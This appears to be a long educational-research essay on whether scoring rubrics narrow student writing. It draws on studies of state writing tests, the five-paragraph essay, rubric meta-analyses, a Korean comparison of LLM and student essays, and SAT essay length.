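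Clearer definitions don't settle whether discussion makes a judgment credible in practice. City University's groups of three worked roughly as Moss recommends. A second instructor read the borderline student's work, a third joined if the first two disagreed, and all three talked until they settled on a decision. But rank or persistence may influence agreement reached this way. Before the large meetings, the program's administrators met privately to rehearse arguments for the verdicts they wanted and to predict who would object. One could check whether the discussions worked by giving the same portfolios to two separate groups and comparing their decisions, which would test the reliability of groups rather than of individual readers.

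### An audit of a Korean rubric

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, looked at which criteria produced the difference in scores between students and language models. Students wrote six of the 30 Korean argumentative essays they used, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama3.1 wrote six each after being told to write at elementary, middle or high school level. All four models were well behind the best models of 2026. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points.

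The models averaged 71.79 and the students 53.44. All three readers ranked every model above the students on average, but the students scored higher on some criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Enough evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
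| Handling of counterarguments | 5 | 1.56 | 2.96 | +1.40 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative expression | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Total for all 16 criteria | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

Spelling and register (whether the language is formal enough for the genre) together contributed 8.19 points, or 44.7 percent, of the models' lead over the students. Every essay by a model got full marks for spelling from every reader. Without those two criteria the models would still have led by about 10 points, and they did better on evidence, counterarguments and structure. The 44.7 percent is a share of the net lead, after subtracting the points by which students led on other criteria. Spelling and register made up about 35 percent of the models' gains before that subtraction.

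Students had the highest average for creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with Qwen2 for creative expression. Readers agreed poorly on all three criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was 0.185 for creative content, 0.158 for creative expression and 0.091 for natural phrasing, compared with 0.605 for the total score. The figure for creative content is close to the 0.2 in the worked example above, and ten readers would raise it to about 0.69 if the disagreement were random. But some of it doesn't look random, because one reader rated every model above the students on natural phrasing and another rated every model below them.

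The scoring scales may have added to the disagreement. Readers had to give creative content either 0 or 10, so a slight difference of opinion could change an essay's score by a tenth of the total available points. Creative expression earned 5 points for one creative instance and 10 for two or more, but readers still disagreed about what qualified as an instance.

The study is small, with only two student essays at each school level, and nobody had validated the rubric. Half of the rubric's points went to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework it adapted. The readers had also helped to write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. If they expected models to be unoriginal, they may have marked down the essays they suspected. Park and Han therefore do not claim that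 students in general write more creatively than models.

Their figures show how much the choice of criteria can matter. If a developer had cut the two creativity criteria and natural phrasing because readers disagreed about them, 75 points would have remained, and the models' lead would have grown from 18 percent of the available points to 31 percent.

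## How teaching and student writing changed under rubric-scored tests

Once a state publishes its rubric, teachers can see which qualities graders will count and have a reason to spend less time on the others. Critics usually point to the result as the five-paragraph essay, in which the first paragraph introduces the topic, the next three each develop one point, and the last sums up. Education Week (2001) notes that many English teachers use the term as shorthand for dry, methodical writing.

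A rubric can encourage five-paragraph essays without mentioning them. A Texas test from the early 1990s had high school students write to their senator about whether all teenagers should do a year of unpaid community service after graduating. The prompt called for convincing reasons but supplied no facts. A student who has never thought about community service still has to fill the page, and three reasons with a paragraph each is an easy plan to remember. Teachers and students don't know the topic in advance, so it helps that the same plan works for school uniforms or a longer school year.

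### From a published rubric to a taught template

States publish samples of student work along with their scoring criteria. The Florida Department of Education, which gave students 45 minutes to answer a prompt, picked student responses to illustrate every score. The *Delaware Student Testing Program Item Sampler* (1999) contains a prompt and a piece of exemplary student work for each of four grades. Such samples are helpful because a word like "adequate" means little until one has read an essay that graders found adequate, but they also give teachers something to copy.

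Teachers may learn something from the samples that the rubric's writers did not intend. *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (Hillocks, 2003) critiques the Texas guide. Texas teachers told Hillocks's team that elaboration was the most important criterion for passing, and the guide illustrates it with a "fully elaborated reason" for opposing community service. The student argues that a year of service would disrupt plans for college or work, and mentions paying $350 a month for a Nissan 280 ZX. Hillocks finds five supporting claims in the paragraph and evidence for only one, the car payments.

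A top-scoring essay in the guide contradicts itself. Its writer says that the three months between high school and college are too short for students to forget much, then argues against a year of service because students forget so much over a three-month summer. The official commentary praises the essay's "convincing evidence". Hillocks thinks such examples taught teachers that adding material of any quality raises the score. One supervisor told him she walked around during the test urging students to write more, which was illegal in Texas.

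Hillocks is a demanding reader, and the prompt is partly to blame, because few adults could produce good evidence about mandatory community service from memory. If no student had any, graders had to distinguish between the essays by something else.

Teachers also use their own students' scores to infer what graders reward. Swain, Graves and Morse (2011), in *A prominent feature analysis of seventh-grade writing*, describe teachers studying papers that the state had scored and returned, looking for "the rubric underneath the rubric". Some decided that the key was the five-paragraph theme. Others thought that graders gave the highest scores to a strong voice, although none of the state's writing rubrics mentioned voice. At least some of these guesses must have been wrong, but even a wrong guess can shape a year of lessons.

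Schools then teach the template itself. An elementary school principal told Hillocks that the staff had considered starting in kindergarten, by teaching children to say they had three reasons for things. A third-grade teacher in the same district used "first, next, last" to make sure every essay had three body paragraphs, and said of the formula, "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" Defenders see the form as a starting point for more sophisticated structures. *The Five-Paragraph Essay and the Deficit Model of Education* argues that teachers under pressure from tests instead spend weeks checking that students have written topic sentences with two supporting examples each.

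Thomas Newkirk, an English professor at the University of New Hampshire, retold an extreme case in Education Week. A teacher preparing kindergartners for a drawing test showed them a picture that had earned the top score of 4, with green and brown ground, a tree, the sky, clouds and the sun. She then showed them one that had earned a 3 because some of these things were less clearly defined. The children revised their own drawings until every one had either reached level 4 or gone up at least a level. The magazine that first described the lesson presented it as a success. Nobody seems to have measured whether the drawings became more alike, but they probably did.

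Occasionally a rubric prescribes the structure of an essay. *Following the "Breadcrumbs" from Committee to Classroom*, a study of how two colleges used rubrics, includes one that a faculty member sent to colleagues in every discipline. It assigned points to each paragraph of a five-paragraph essay. A professor at the other college gave students a rubric that capped the grade for a final project at a D if it had few or no primary sources and at a C if it had no argument, but did not prescribe the project's structure.

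The five-paragraph theme is older than most rubric-scored testing. Tremmel, in *Laying Our Burden Down*, studied writing about composition teaching back to 1897 and dates the form to the 1950s, about two decades before large testing programs began adding essay sections. Education Week (2016) reports that some scholars trace it to classical rhetoric, and that surprisingly little research compares it with other ways of teaching writing. State rubrics therefore can't have created the form, although they may have spread it or made it more rigid. Bowles, in *The Five Paragraph Theme Teaches Beyond the Test*, remembers an excellent high school teacher who taught a similar structure as a format to adapt to different tasks. Bowles thinks it often became a strict formula as high-stakes testing increased.

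### Five states with different tests

The best evidence that tests affect how widely teachers use the formula comes from *The Testing Trap* (Hillocks, 2002), which compares Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. Hillocks chose these states because their writing assessments differed. His team interviewed more than 350 people, including teachers and administrators in six districts in each state, and read the states' guides and teaching materials. The table shows how many interviewees in four of the states described teaching the five-paragraph theme or a similar formula.

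| State | What students had to write | Taught a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A response in 40 minutes to a prompt with no information | 72% |
| Texas | A response to a similar prompt, with nearly a full school day to write | Nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | A portfolio of several pieces on topics they chose, over a year or more | 6% |
| New York (11th grade) | Four essays, three of them about texts supplied with the test | 5% |

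The gap between the top and bottom of the table is very large, but its cause is harder to identify because each state introduced its rubric together with a prompt, a time limit and consequences for doing badly. In a later review, *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003*, Hillocks criticized several of these conditions, including severe time limits, topics that may not interest students, and the reduction of writing to forms such as the five-paragraph theme.

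The comparison rules out some simple explanations. High stakes alone can't explain the formula, since Hillocks describes the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, where the formula was more common. A short time limit alone can't explain it either, because Texas students had most of a day. The wording of the rubrics differed less than one might expect. Kentucky's criteria called for elaboration, as did those in Texas and Illinois, but few Kentucky teachers taught the formula.

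Kentucky and New York differ most clearly from Texas and Illinois in that their students had something to write about. They either chose their own topics or had texts in front of them, so they had less need of a plan for producing three reasons from nothing. I would not attribute the whole difference to the prompts, though. New York's guide required evidence, while teachers in Texas and Illinois learned from the sample essays that they could do without it. Four states are too few to separate these influences, and the states may also have had different teaching traditions before the tests began. A review published by JALT, an association of language teachers in Japan, suggests that Hillocks may take too simple a view of how exams affect teaching.

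The percentages also come from interviews, so they measure how many teachers talked about the five-paragraph theme. They don't measure whether those teachers also taught other forms, or how similar students' essays were. Separating the rubric's effect from that of the rest of the test would take an experiment, and researchers have run a few.

### Teachers in Vermont and Kentucky

Vermont's portfolios strongly affected lessons, though their scores proved very unreliable. The clearest account is of mathematics, where graders scored students' solutions to extended problems on seven criteria. In *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, Stecher and Mitchell (1995) surveyed 20 fourth-grade teachers from a random sample of schools and interviewed each by telephone for about an hour. They called what they found "rubric-driven instruction".

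Almost all the teachers said the rubric affected which problem-solving skills they taught, and the seven skills they mentioned most often all appeared in it. They also said they rejected otherwise useful problems if students' answers could not be scored on all seven criteria. "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't," one teacher said. Rejecting a problem narrows students' work before they write anything, so a study that compared only the finished portfolios with the rubric would miss this narrowing.

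Only three of the 20 teachers raised concerns that the rubric made students do unnatural things. One objected to a criterion that rewarded students for extending a solution to more complicated situations, saying that nobody who solves a problem goes on to ask how it applies to the rest of their life.

Stecher and Mitchell suspect that teachers relied on the rubric partly because they were unsure about problem solving. It had not been prominent in their lessons before, and 40 percent struggled to define it. The rubric gave them a concrete list. If so, better training might reduce their reliance on the rubric without any change to its wording. The portfolios did not yet carry high stakes, so official pressure was not the main cause, although teachers knew that the stakes might rise.

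The same teachers reported large gains. All of them emphasized problem solving far more than before, and they said the program had taught them that mathematics is more than computation. Vermont's rubric thus restricted teachers' choice of problems within a curriculum that the portfolios had just broadened. Lessons in 1994 were narrower than an ideal course in problem solving but broader than lessons from a few years earlier.

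Both changes took time from other work. In a RAND study of the first full year of Vermont's portfolio program, teachers reported spending an average of six hours a week on portfolios. Education Week reported that educators there nevertheless called the program a "worthwhile burden". A year later, *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) reported that many mathematics teachers felt the new emphasis on problem solving and communication came at the expense of other parts of the curriculum.

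All this evidence comes from what teachers and principals said about their own schools. RAND also used surveys in Kentucky. For *The Effects of Standards-Based Assessment on Classroom Practices*, Stecher, Barron and colleagues (1998) asked mathematics teachers in grades 5 and 8 and writing teachers in grades 4 and 7 how the state's assessment had affected their curriculum and teaching. Teachers who have put years into a reform may see more improvement than a visitor would. Rising test scores would not show whether the improvement was real, since some of Kentucky's gains did not appear on other tests.

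McDonnell and Choisser (1997), in *Testing and Teaching*, gathered more direct evidence about lessons. They interviewed 139 teachers and administrators and collected assignments and daily logs from 23 teachers in Kentucky and 23 in North Carolina. Classroom activities were reasonably consistent with the goals of the new state tests, but the teaching did not match the conceptual understanding the tests were supposed to measure. This is what one would expect if teachers copied the visible features of the tests, because setting more extended writing tasks is easier than teaching students to reason well in them.

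### Counting the studies

In *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control*, Au (2007) coded the themes of 49 qualitative studies of high-stakes tests in US schools to look for an overall pattern. He recorded whether the subject matter teachers covered had shrunk or grown, whether they taught it in test-sized fragments or as a connected whole, and whether lessons had moved toward lecturing or toward student-led activities.

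| What changed | Studies reporting narrowing | Studies reporting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | 34 (contracted) | 14 (expanded) |
| Form of knowledge | 24 (fragmented) | 10 (integrated) |
| Teaching | 32 (more teacher-centered) | 6 (more student-centered) |

Studies more often found that testing narrowed teaching, but it sometimes expanded teaching too. In one study, social studies teachers added writing instruction to their courses because the state tested writing. New York's history exam included an essay based on documents, and some teachers preparing students for it taught them to read sources critically when they might otherwise have drilled facts. Au concludes that the effect depends heavily on how the test is built, which fits what Hillocks found.

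The numbers count studies, so we can't use them to work out what share of schools narrowed their teaching. Au acknowledges that the researchers were mostly looking for changes caused by tests, which makes cases where nothing changed harder to find. Only two of the 49 studies reported no changes. It was also often unclear whether teaching changed all year or just in the weeks before a test.

Au studied high-stakes testing of every kind, including multiple choice, which is the bigger problem for a question about rubrics. Only nine of the 49 studies focused on English or language arts. One of the 49 is Hillocks's *The Testing Trap*, so Au's count is not independent of Hillocks's evidence. In his table, Au codes the book only under contraction and fragmentation, although in the text he also cites it for teachers who taught writing as a process rather than as a series of steps. Because the codes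 apply to the whole book, they can't show that teaching differed from state to state.

### The students' papers

None of this establishes that the students' writing became more alike, because showing that requires reading what they wrote. Mabry (1999) argued in *Writing to the Rubric* that standardizing writing assessment makes scoring more reliable and comparisons easier, but that standardized writing is not good, because good writing demands individual expression.

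Swain and colleagues read 464 papers by seventh graders at three middle schools in the southeastern US. The students had all written on the same day, under the same time limit and on the same topic, which was apparently what they enjoyed doing outside school. The team of 12 experienced English teachers worked without a rubric and noted whatever stood out in each paper. They identified 32 features, including metaphors, vivid verbs and faulty spelling.

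The researchers describe the writing as individual and sometimes idiosyncratic. One student claimed to be as fast as a bullet on a skateboard. Another liked to let the breeze roll through while waiting for a fish to bite. A third defended a list of hobbies with "every reason I put down on this paper", which is phrased like a conclusion but adds no content. The state's scores reflected little of this variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, 425 of the 464 papers got a 2 or a 3.

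The team combined its features into a single score for each paper, which correlated with the state's score at 0.54. State graders and the 12 teachers therefore valued some of the same things, but much of what struck the teachers did not show up consistently in the state's scores. Part of the difference may be noise, because only one state grader read each paper.

This is useful evidence against the strongest claims about uniformity, because students who took a rubric-scored test on a single prompt did not all write the same essay. But Swain and colleagues had no papers from before the test, or from students who did not take it, so they could not tell whether the writing had become less varied. Both school districts had also invested heavily in training their writing teachers, which may have kept students from using the worst formulas. The features they recorded were mostly local, such as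 a simile about a skateboard, so the essays could differ in these details and still share a five-paragraph structure.

### Australia and England

Australia's national tests, known as NAPLAN, resemble the Illinois and Texas model. Students in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 write to a set prompt under a time limit, and markers use a published guide with sample scripts. The guide for persuasive writing has ten criteria, with up to six marks for spelling and up to five for ideas. In a 2018 report for an Australian teachers' union, the American writing researcher Les Perelman argued that the test gave far too much weight to mechanics. A teacher can raise marks faster with spelling lists than with discussions of ideas. This gives teachers an incentive to narrow their lessons, but it doesn't show how many did.

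England's primary school writing assessment provides clearer evidence about rubrics because it has no common prompt or time limit. At the end of primary school, teachers judge a range of each pupil's classroom writing against a government framework that lists what the pupil should be able to do. Under the version introduced in 2016, pupils had to show every listed item to reach the expected standard, including passive verbs and some correct use of semicolons. This gave teachers a reason to ask for a semicolon in a story that was better without one, and critics complained that pupils were stuffing their work with features to satisfy the list.

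From the 2017-18 school year, the government allowed teachers to overlook a particular weakness if the writing was otherwise good enough. If the list had been distorting pupils' writing, they should have used the listed features less often once they could omit one and still meet the standard. In November 2025 the Curriculum and Assessment Review, an independent review commissioned by the government, recommended reviewing the writing framework again, with more attention to fluency.

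### Teaching to a different guide

Hillocks did not conclude that schools should stop writing to a scoring guide. At Maine West High School, near Chicago, he advised a program that spent five or six weeks teaching ninth graders to argue. He also wrote the scoring guide, in which he directed graders to look at students' evidence, whether it was relevant, and how they dealt with objections.

Unlike the Texas prompts, these gave students a text about a security policy at a fictional school or shopping mall, tables of figures for five years, and a page of comments from people involved. Students had one class period to read and plan and another to write. Scores rose by more than 1.2 standard deviations over the year. If scores follow a bell curve, an average score at the end of the year would have ranked near the top tenth at the start.

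In one of the later papers, a student argues that the school needs more cameras because battery cases rose from 40 to 107 while enrollment grew by only about 150 students a year. The student also considers the cost of extra security, which counts against the proposal. The student had learned to use evidence but kept the familiar structure, with a tidy introduction and a last paragraph that begins "In conclusion".

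The gain is large, but the graders were looking for exactly what the teachers had taught. Hillocks also reports no comparison group, and ninth graders would probably have improved somewhat over a year anyway. The program changed the lessons, the prompt and the guide together, so its results don't show how much the guide contributed.

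## Whether the rubric itself narrows student work

Teachers also hand out rubrics for ordinary classwork, which doesn't have the state tests' prompts, time limits and penalties. If a rubric narrows writing by itself, it should do so there too.

### Three essays in California

*The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (Goodrich Andrade, 2001) describes an experiment with 242 eighth graders in nine classes at two California schools. The students wrote three essays about a month apart, each in two drafts. Some classes received a rubric before they started each essay, and an adult spent less than 40 minutes explaining it. The other classes did the same assignments without it. The table shows the estimated effect of the rubric on a four-point scale, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades and test scores.

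| Essay | Essays scored | Effect of the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 106 | 0.00 |
| Story of a journey | 37 | +0.49 |
| Historical fiction or a personal challenge | 160 | Boys +0.12, girls −0.31 |

Only the effect on the journey story was statistically significant. That comparison included 26 students with the rubric and 11 without. The 11 all had the same teacher, so her lessons may explain part of the gap between the groups. She had also made her students write down the criteria, which could have reduced the gap.

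The graders scored the stories with essentially the same rubric the students had seen. The assignment asked for a story that let readers enter the journey and understand what it meant to the writer. The rubric added more specific demands, including dialogue, a general lesson and at least five paragraphs. A student whose draft fell one point short on three of the seven criteria because it lacked these things could add a line of dialogue, a moral and some paragraph breaks. That would raise the average score by 3/7, or about 0.43, which is most of the effect in the table.

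Some students seem to have done roughly this. Goodrich Andrade reports that students who had the rubric used little dialogue and often tacked on the lesson as an afterthought, in one case beginning "I learned a valuable lesson that day". But she found they also generally paid more attention to the purpose of the journey, the characters and the action. If every story in a class ends with a moral, the endings become more alike, but if the students also describe their own journeys in more detail, the rest of their stories may differ more than before. We can't tell from the scores which change was larger.

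At the end of the study, she asked students how teachers tell excellent work from very good work. At the school where rubrics were new, students who had not received them tended to mention spelling, punctuation and neatness, if they named any criteria at all. Students who had received them also mentioned word choice (20 times), voice (8) and being interesting (7), none of which came up in the other group, so the rubric broadened their idea of what counted. At the other school, three answers from the rubric group mentioned writing five paragraphs, and none from the comparison group did. Eighth graders who think neatness earns an A may not have been aiming for originality in the first place, so whether a rubric narrows writing depends partly on what students would have aimed for without it.

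### Higher scores on the same criteria

The most recent meta-analysis, *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023), pools 21 studies that compared the academic performance of students with and without rubrics. On average, students with rubrics scored 0.57 standard deviations higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.83.

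Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Correcting for moderate publication bias reduces the estimate to 0.45, and correcting for severe bias reduces it to 0.33. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 would put the average student with a rubric ahead of about 67 percent of students without one. But results vary a lot between studies. Panadero and colleagues would expect a new study's effect to fall between −0.56 and 1.70, so a new study could plausibly find that a rubric lowered scores.

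They also note that rubrics both guide the students and measure the improvement, which may enlarge the effect. The gains can still be real, since a student who learns from a rubric to answer objections, and does so, has learned something worthwhile. But the score leaves out whatever the student gave up. If an essay gains a counterargument and loses its best joke, and the rubric has no criterion for humor, the graders record only the gain. We would therefore expect higher rubric scores whether or not rubrics narrow writing.

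It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the rubric. Jonsson, in *Rubrics as a way of providing transparency in assessment*, says that studies that gave students a rubric with little or no training typically found small, partial or no effects. He cites his 2013 review with Panadero, which found quite limited evidence that a rubric alone improves performance and better evidence for rubrics combined with activities such as self-assessment. The 2023 meta-analysis doesn't resolve this. It says that every study combined the rubric with self-assessment or peer assessment, but a follow-up by the same team lists three that did not, including the California experiment.

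In that follow-up, *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) try to explain why results differ so much. In the 15 higher-quality studies they examine, the listed effects range from −0.25 to 1.62. In the successful studies, teachers usually explained the rubric, and students wrote something, got feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised it. These practices are sensible, but they don't fully explain the differences, because three of the six less successful studies included all of them too.

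Jonsson and colleagues describe one successful lesson in detail. Elementary school students underlined a phrase in the rubric in colored pencil, such as "clearly states an opinion", and then marked where they had done it in their own draft. If they couldn't find it anywhere, they wrote themselves a reminder to fix it. This exercise raises scores, but it could also make essays more alike, because every child checks a draft against the same phrases and is given no reason to protect anything else in it.

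If rubrics mostly need this sort of teaching to raise scores, a rubric that a teacher hands out and never mentions again probably doesn't change students' writing much, for better or worse. Instructions as simple as "at least five paragraphs" may be exceptions.

### Expecting to be judged

A rubric also reminds students that someone will judge their work, and that alone may affect it. In 1979 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published an experiment in which women made artworks, some of whom expected an evaluation. As Amabile (1985) summarizes the main result, artists rated these women's work less creative than the work of those who didn't expect one. Later experiments found the same effect in art and writing. She attributes the effect to outside pressures undermining intrinsic motivation, which is interest in the task for its own sake.

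In the 1979 experiment, however, one group's creativity ratings rose after Amabile told the women exactly what the judges would look for. A rubric also tells people what judges will look for, so this result may well favor rubrics. But judges rate the creativity of each work separately, so average ratings can rise even as the works become more alike. Suppose 20 people make collages with ten different layouts and average 3 out of 5 for creativity. Another 20 people hear that judges like bold asymmetry, all use the same asymmetrical layout, and average 4.

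A set of 20 collages can also be varied even if every one of them is dull. The ratings still give some information about variety, since a judge who sees the same layout for the twentieth time may stop finding it creative. But that depends on the judge comparing the works with each other, and a teacher who reads one essay at a time against a rubric may not do that.

Tests of divergent thinking, which ask people for many answers to an open question, show a similar split. The meta-analysis *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* found that explicit instructions raised originality scores but didn't significantly change how many ideas, or how many kinds of idea, people had. These measures describe the range of one person's answers, so even they don't show whether different people began to give the same answers.

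*Gender Differences in the Effects of Anticipated Evaluation on Creativity* (Baer, 1997) reports the experiment closest to a school writing assignment. Baer had 128 eighth graders write poems and stories under conditions that favored either intrinsic or extrinsic motivation, and experts judged the results. The girls' creativity fell markedly under the extrinsic conditions, but the boys' did not. The third California essay, on which girls did worse with the rubric, is only weak evidence of the same pattern, because the difference between the rubric's effects on girls and on boys was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and students wrote the essay while rushing to meet new graduation requirements. Panadero and colleagues found no general difference between the sexes across their studies.

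### Torrance's case against explicit criteria

The British researcher Harry Torrance (2007) argues in *Assessment as learning* that "criteria compliance" has come to replace learning in post-secondary education and training. Students find out what earns each grade, tutors coach them to produce it, and meeting the explicit criteria becomes the whole course.

His evidence comes from a larger project in England and North Wales, reported in full in *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (Torrance, Colley and colleagues, 2005). The researchers interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, in schools, colleges, workplaces and adult education. One student described a sheet, handed out at the start of each module, that listed what to do for an E, for a D, and so on. Students submitted drafts, received comments tied to the criteria, and revised.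 One tutor might see the same piece of work three times. Another described giving students "writing frames, templates to fill in, bullet points to follow", and a third had written a crib sheet of technical words because examiners wanted to see them.

Torrance and colleagues credit clear criteria with keeping more learners on their courses and helping them gain qualifications, but they question what those learners are succeeding at. A later case study of a college engineering program, *A study of BTEC National assessment practice*, also found a focus on meeting the criteria, with students improving the same piece of work over several attempts.

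The interviews are good evidence of how tutors and students behaved, but weaker evidence about the work students produced, because they can't show that students learned less or that their assignments became more alike. The cause of any narrowing is also uncertain. Templates and crib sheets probably do make assignments more alike, but tutors wrote them because the grades mattered to the students and the colleges. If the exam had been the same but the criteria had been secret, tutors might have taught from past papers instead.

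The project came across something close to a comparison group by accident. An external verifier, who checks colleges' assessment, told two colleges not to share the criteria for one sport and recreation award, although the handbook contained no such rule. The tutors also kept their help to a minimum. Comparing these students' assignments with work from courses that shared their criteria would have been interesting, but the effect of withholding the criteria would have been hard to separate from the effect of giving little help.

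### The reply from rubric researchers

In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) extracted 93 passages from 27 publications and looked for the evidence behind them. They found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence was "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed that rubrics are only for high-stakes tests and final grades.

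The defenders of rubrics are right about much of this. According to Campbell and Bokhove's *Revitalising rubrics*, the review attributes the narrowing of the curriculum to high stakes rather than to rubrics. That fits the evidence from state tests, where researchers could rarely separate the effects of the stakes from those of the rubrics. It also explains why a teacher who uses a rubric only to help students revise might not recognize the critics' description.

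Panadero and Jonsson's answer to the charge of criteria compliance is less convincing. According to Campbell and Bokhove, the review says research tends to show the opposite, with students using rubrics to understand expectations, monitor their own work and improve it. But Torrance's students did that too when they read the sheet, compared their drafts with it and raised their grades. Panadero and Jonsson call this self-regulated learning, while Torrance calls it compliance. Both sides predict higher scores, so the scores can't settle the disagreement. It is over whether the students could later write well without a sheet, and whether they lost anything the sheet did not mention.

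Some criticisms of rubrics don't depend on data. Sadler argues that no list of criteria can anticipate every relevant quality. This is a claim about what lists can do, so counterexamples could challenge it, but the lack of an experiment doesn't count against it. But the claim that rubrics make students' work more alike is a prediction, and people who make it should have evidence.

But the weakness of that evidence doesn't show that rubrics are harmless. A lack of reported harm is reassuring only if researchers would probably have noticed the harm. The 2023 meta-analysis covered academic performance, self-regulated learning and self-efficacy (students' confidence that they can do the task), but not similarity between texts. A study that measures only scores can't detect a loss of variety. Some of the experiments were also too small to reliably detect small effects on scores. Goodrich Andrade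 calculated that her sample of persuasive essays gave her only a 31 percent chance of detecting one. Five years after the review, Jonsson and colleagues still called the picture of rubrics' possible negative effects limited and incomplete.

### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could test the prediction directly without much difficulty. They could recruit classes that don't already use rubrics, give them all the same few assignments, and randomly divide the classes into four groups.

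| | Essay counts toward the grade | Essay does not count |
|---|---|---|
| **Rubric** | Group A | Group B |
| **No rubric** | Group C | Group D |

If ungraded students who have the rubric (group B) write more similar essays than ungraded students who don't (group D), the rubric narrows writing even when nothing is at stake. If B and D are equally varied but graded students with the rubric (group A) write more similar essays than graded students without it (group C), rubrics narrow writing only when grades depend on them, which is close to Panadero and Jonsson's position. If A and C are equally varied but their essays are more alike than those in B and D, the critics should blame grades instead of rubrics.

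Teachers in groups A and B would spend one lesson explaining the rubric. Teachers in groups C and D would spend the same time on revision, without a list of criteria, so that the rubric groups did not get more teaching. No students would see sample essays, since they might copy them.

Randomizing whole classes is better than randomizing individual students, because students in the same room would share the rubric, but it requires a much larger trial. Students in the same class tend to resemble each other, so each extra student adds less information than a student from a new class would. The usual correction divides the number of students by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 5.8, so 1,000 students in 40 classes would provide about as much information about average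 scores as 172 unrelated students. Counting pairs of essays exaggerates the sample size even more, because 250 students produce 31,125 pairs but come from only ten classes.

Researchers would then measure how similar the essays are, comparing only essays on the same assignment by students in different classes, because classmates may have talked about the topic. They should correct the spelling first so that a drop in misspellings doesn't count as a loss of variety. It would also help to have readers who have never seen the rubric judge the essays' quality, since essays can become more alike because they improved. If the rubric makes essays both better and more alike, schools may decide to accept the loss of variety, at least for students who are still learning to organize a paragraph.

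It would also matter which features of the essays became more alike. If the rubric requires a clear opinion and more students state one, it has worked as intended. If more students also choose the same opinion, or support it with the same example, the rubric has affected choices it doesn't cover. A final essay a few months later, written without a rubric by all students, would test Torrance's worry that students learn only to comply.

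The experiments in the meta-analysis all had control groups, and many involved writing. If the researchers kept the students' essays, someone could start by comparing how similar the essays are in each group, without recruiting new classes. The 11 journey stories written without a rubric are too few to learn much from, but the 160 essays from the third assignment might be enough for a rough first answer.

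## How writers raise scores without writing better

Students who have a rubric usually score higher, whether through learning, narrow coaching or gaming. Learning improves the student's ability, so one who learns to answer objections will do it in a history essay as well as on the state test. Narrow coaching teaches a real skill that is of little use outside one test, such as planning a persuasive essay in three minutes. Gaming raises the score without improving the writing to match, as when a student pads an essay because graders like long ones.

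To help tell these apart, researchers can give students a different test of the same ability, or ask careful readers who don't share the original grader's habits to judge the same essay.

| | Score on the usual test | Score on a different test | Careful readers' opinion of the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises | Rises | Better |
| Narrow coaching | Rises | Rises little, if at all | Better, for this kind of essay |
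| Gaming | Rises | Rises little, if at all | No better |

Real cases are messier. A student who has memorized an excellent paragraph may impress careful readers and still be unable to write another.

### Length and the SAT essay

In March 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, its college entrance exam. Two graders each scored it from 1 to 6. Les Perelman, who helped direct undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspected that the graders were rewarding length. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reports that Perelman counted the words in 54 graded samples that the College Board had made public. The shortest, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman said that someone who graded the samples by length without reading them would be "right over 90 percent of the time". The article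 gives this hit rate but no correlation between length and score.

College Board officials replied that the relationship between length and score was weaker than he claimed. They said graders also rewarded good short essays, but the College Board had mistakenly not published any. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw then analyzed a much larger sample, 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. They found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score, which means that length accounted for 39 percent of the variance in scores. One essay of only 220 words got 11 points out of 12.

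Both results are probably accurate for their own samples. The College Board chose Perelman's 54 essays to illustrate the score levels, so they were likely to be clear cases. In the larger sample, if prediction errors follow a bell curve, length alone would predict a score to within half a point on the six-point scale a little over half the time, far below 90 percent. A correlation of 0.62 is still strong, though, given that length isn't one of the SAT's scoring criteria.

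By my calculation from Kobrin and colleagues' figures, an extra 100 words went with about 1.3 more points out of 12. This doesn't show that padding works, because the longer essays came from different students, who may have had more to say. The researchers suggest a better test, in which graders would score essays that make the same points with the same examples and differ only in length.

Essay length predicts scores best when students have little time. Perelman compared several assessments in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* and found that length predicted 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores on 25-minute essays, about 20 percent when students had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. The assessments also differed in other ways, so time may not be the whole explanation. But it makes sense that when people have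 to write about something they have never considered, the number of words partly measures how many ideas they came up with.

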